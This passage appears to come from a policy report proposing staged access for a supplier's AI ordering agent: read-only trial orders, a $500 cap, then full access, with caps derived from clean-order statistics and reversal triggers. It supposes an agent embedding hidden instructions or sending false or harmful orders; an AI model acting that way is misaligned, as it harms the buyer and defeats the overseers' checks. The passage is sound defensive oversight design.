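| Read-only | Read the parts list and draft trial orders that have no effect | 300 trial orders in a row that match the supplier's records and contain no hidden instruction | One hidden instruction, which returns the agent to suspension |
| Capped transactions | Complete orders of up to $500 | 3,000 orders in a row without confirmed harm | One harmful order or an unannounced model change, which returns the agent to read-only access |
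| Full access | Complete orders of up to $5,000 alone, and up to $50,000 with human approval | Six months without confirmed harm, after which the extra checks end | One harmful order, which restores the $500 cap |

The trial orders are necessary because read-only access does not test the function that failed. An agent that only reads a parts list could have a perfect record and still send a false order on its first day of trading. Trial orders go to an isolated mailbox, and staff compare them with the supplier's own records. The parts list should contain nothing that the manufacturer would mind a competitor seeing.

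The caps follow from the statistics. Suppose the manufacturer will accept an expected loss of at most $5 per order, and that a harmful order costs no more than its value. After *n* clean orders, the failure rate could be as high as *3/n*, so the largest safe cap is:

*5 ÷ (3/n) = 5n/3*

This gives a limit of $500 per order after 300 clean trial orders and $5,000 after 3,000 clean real ones. The first stage takes 15 days at 20 orders a day, and the second takes 30 days at 100 a day. Trusting the agent alone with a $50,000 order would require 30,000 clean orders, or 300 days at 100 a day, so larger orders still need human approval under full access.

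The reversal triggers are strict enough that even a good agent may set one off. An agent that causes harm only once in 10,000 orders has about a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 3,000. A single harmful order should therefore move the agent back one stage rather than lead to severance. After the reversal, the count starts again from zero. The supplier should not be able to restart indefinitely, though, because a faulty agent would eventually pass by luck. After a second reversal, the agent could return to suspension until the supplier provides a new explanation of the cause.

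Software can reverse a stage immediately, since a delay could be expensive and a mistake is easy to correct. A person should approve each increase in access, after checking that the agent is still the version that met the condition for it. The manufacturer should also commit to deciding within a few days of the agent meeting the condition. Otherwise, a supplier that has done everything asked of it could remain at the $500 cap because nobody has looked at the file.
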